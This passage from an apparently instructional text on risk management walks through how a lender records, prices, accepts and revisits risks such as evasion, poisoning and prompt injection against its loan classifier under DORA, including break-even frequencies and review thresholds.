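| Evasion | €72,000 | Review large loans; reject adversarial training | Ten frauds get past the review in a year |
| Prompt injection | €20,000 | Limit the assistant's access | The assistant gets a new tool or source of data |
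| Poisoning | €15,000 | Accept the rest after access control; reject the provenance check | Someone confirms an attack on this or a similar lender |
| Extraction | €10,000 | Accept; reject query limits for now | The classifier starts returning scores to applicants |

The record should also state the assumptions behind these figures. For poisoning, it should give the range from 0.005 to 0.2, the break-even frequency of 0.076 and the names of the analysts who made the estimate. A later manager who saw only "€15,000, accepted" could not tell how uncertain the figure was. The record should also list the rejected options and their prices, because a cheaper provenance check might be worth buying.

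Each risk has an owner, but the board has to accept the largest remaining losses. Under DORA, a firm's management body is ultimately responsible for these risks and sets the budget for dealing with them. The board should therefore see the chance of a large loss over several years as well as the yearly average. If access control works by preventing attacks, it lowers the expected frequency of ransomware from 0.10 to 0.06 a year, and the chance of at least one successful attack in the next five years from 39% to 26%. By approving the plan, the board accepts roughly a one-in-four chance of losing €4 million in that time.

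### Events that reopen the assessment

DORA requires firms to review their whole framework for managing these risks at least once a year, after a major incident, and when a supervisor, audit or test calls for it. All but the smallest firms must also carry out a new risk assessment after each major change to systems or processes. The lender has to decide what counts as a major change to a model. In its record, it includes buying training data from another company but excludes routine retraining on its own loans. It also includes letting the classifier approve larger loans without a person's involvement, because that would increase the damage from both evasion and poisoning.

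The European Commission requires firms to review accepted risks every year, checking whether the risks have changed, which countermeasures are available, and whether the reasons for accepting the risks still hold. At this lender, the third check would include rechecking the break-even frequencies. If the price of adversarial training fell from €90,000 to €20,000, its break-even frequency with manual review in place would fall from 50 frauds a year to about 11. The lender expects 12, so it should reconsider the purchase.

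The events in the table need thresholds that chance alone will rarely reach. The lender expects 12 evasion frauds a year without manual review and 4.8 with it. If that estimate is right and the frauds are independent, ten or more will get past the review in only about 2.5% of years. Ten in one year would therefore be a good reason to revisit the estimate, but not enough to justify buying adversarial training. The break-even figure of 50 frauds a year includes the 30 that the review would stop, so about 20 a year would have to get through before the training paid for itself.

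A similar count wouldn't work for poisoning, because even at the break-even frequency the lender would expect only one successful attack in 13 years. It has to respond to a single confirmed case. The chance of at least one attack in the coming year is about 2% if the true frequency is 0.02 a year, and about 18% if it is 0.2. If an attack on the lender's own model is confirmed in that year, the manager should ask for a new quote for the provenance check, because such an attack is about nine times as likely under the higher estimate.
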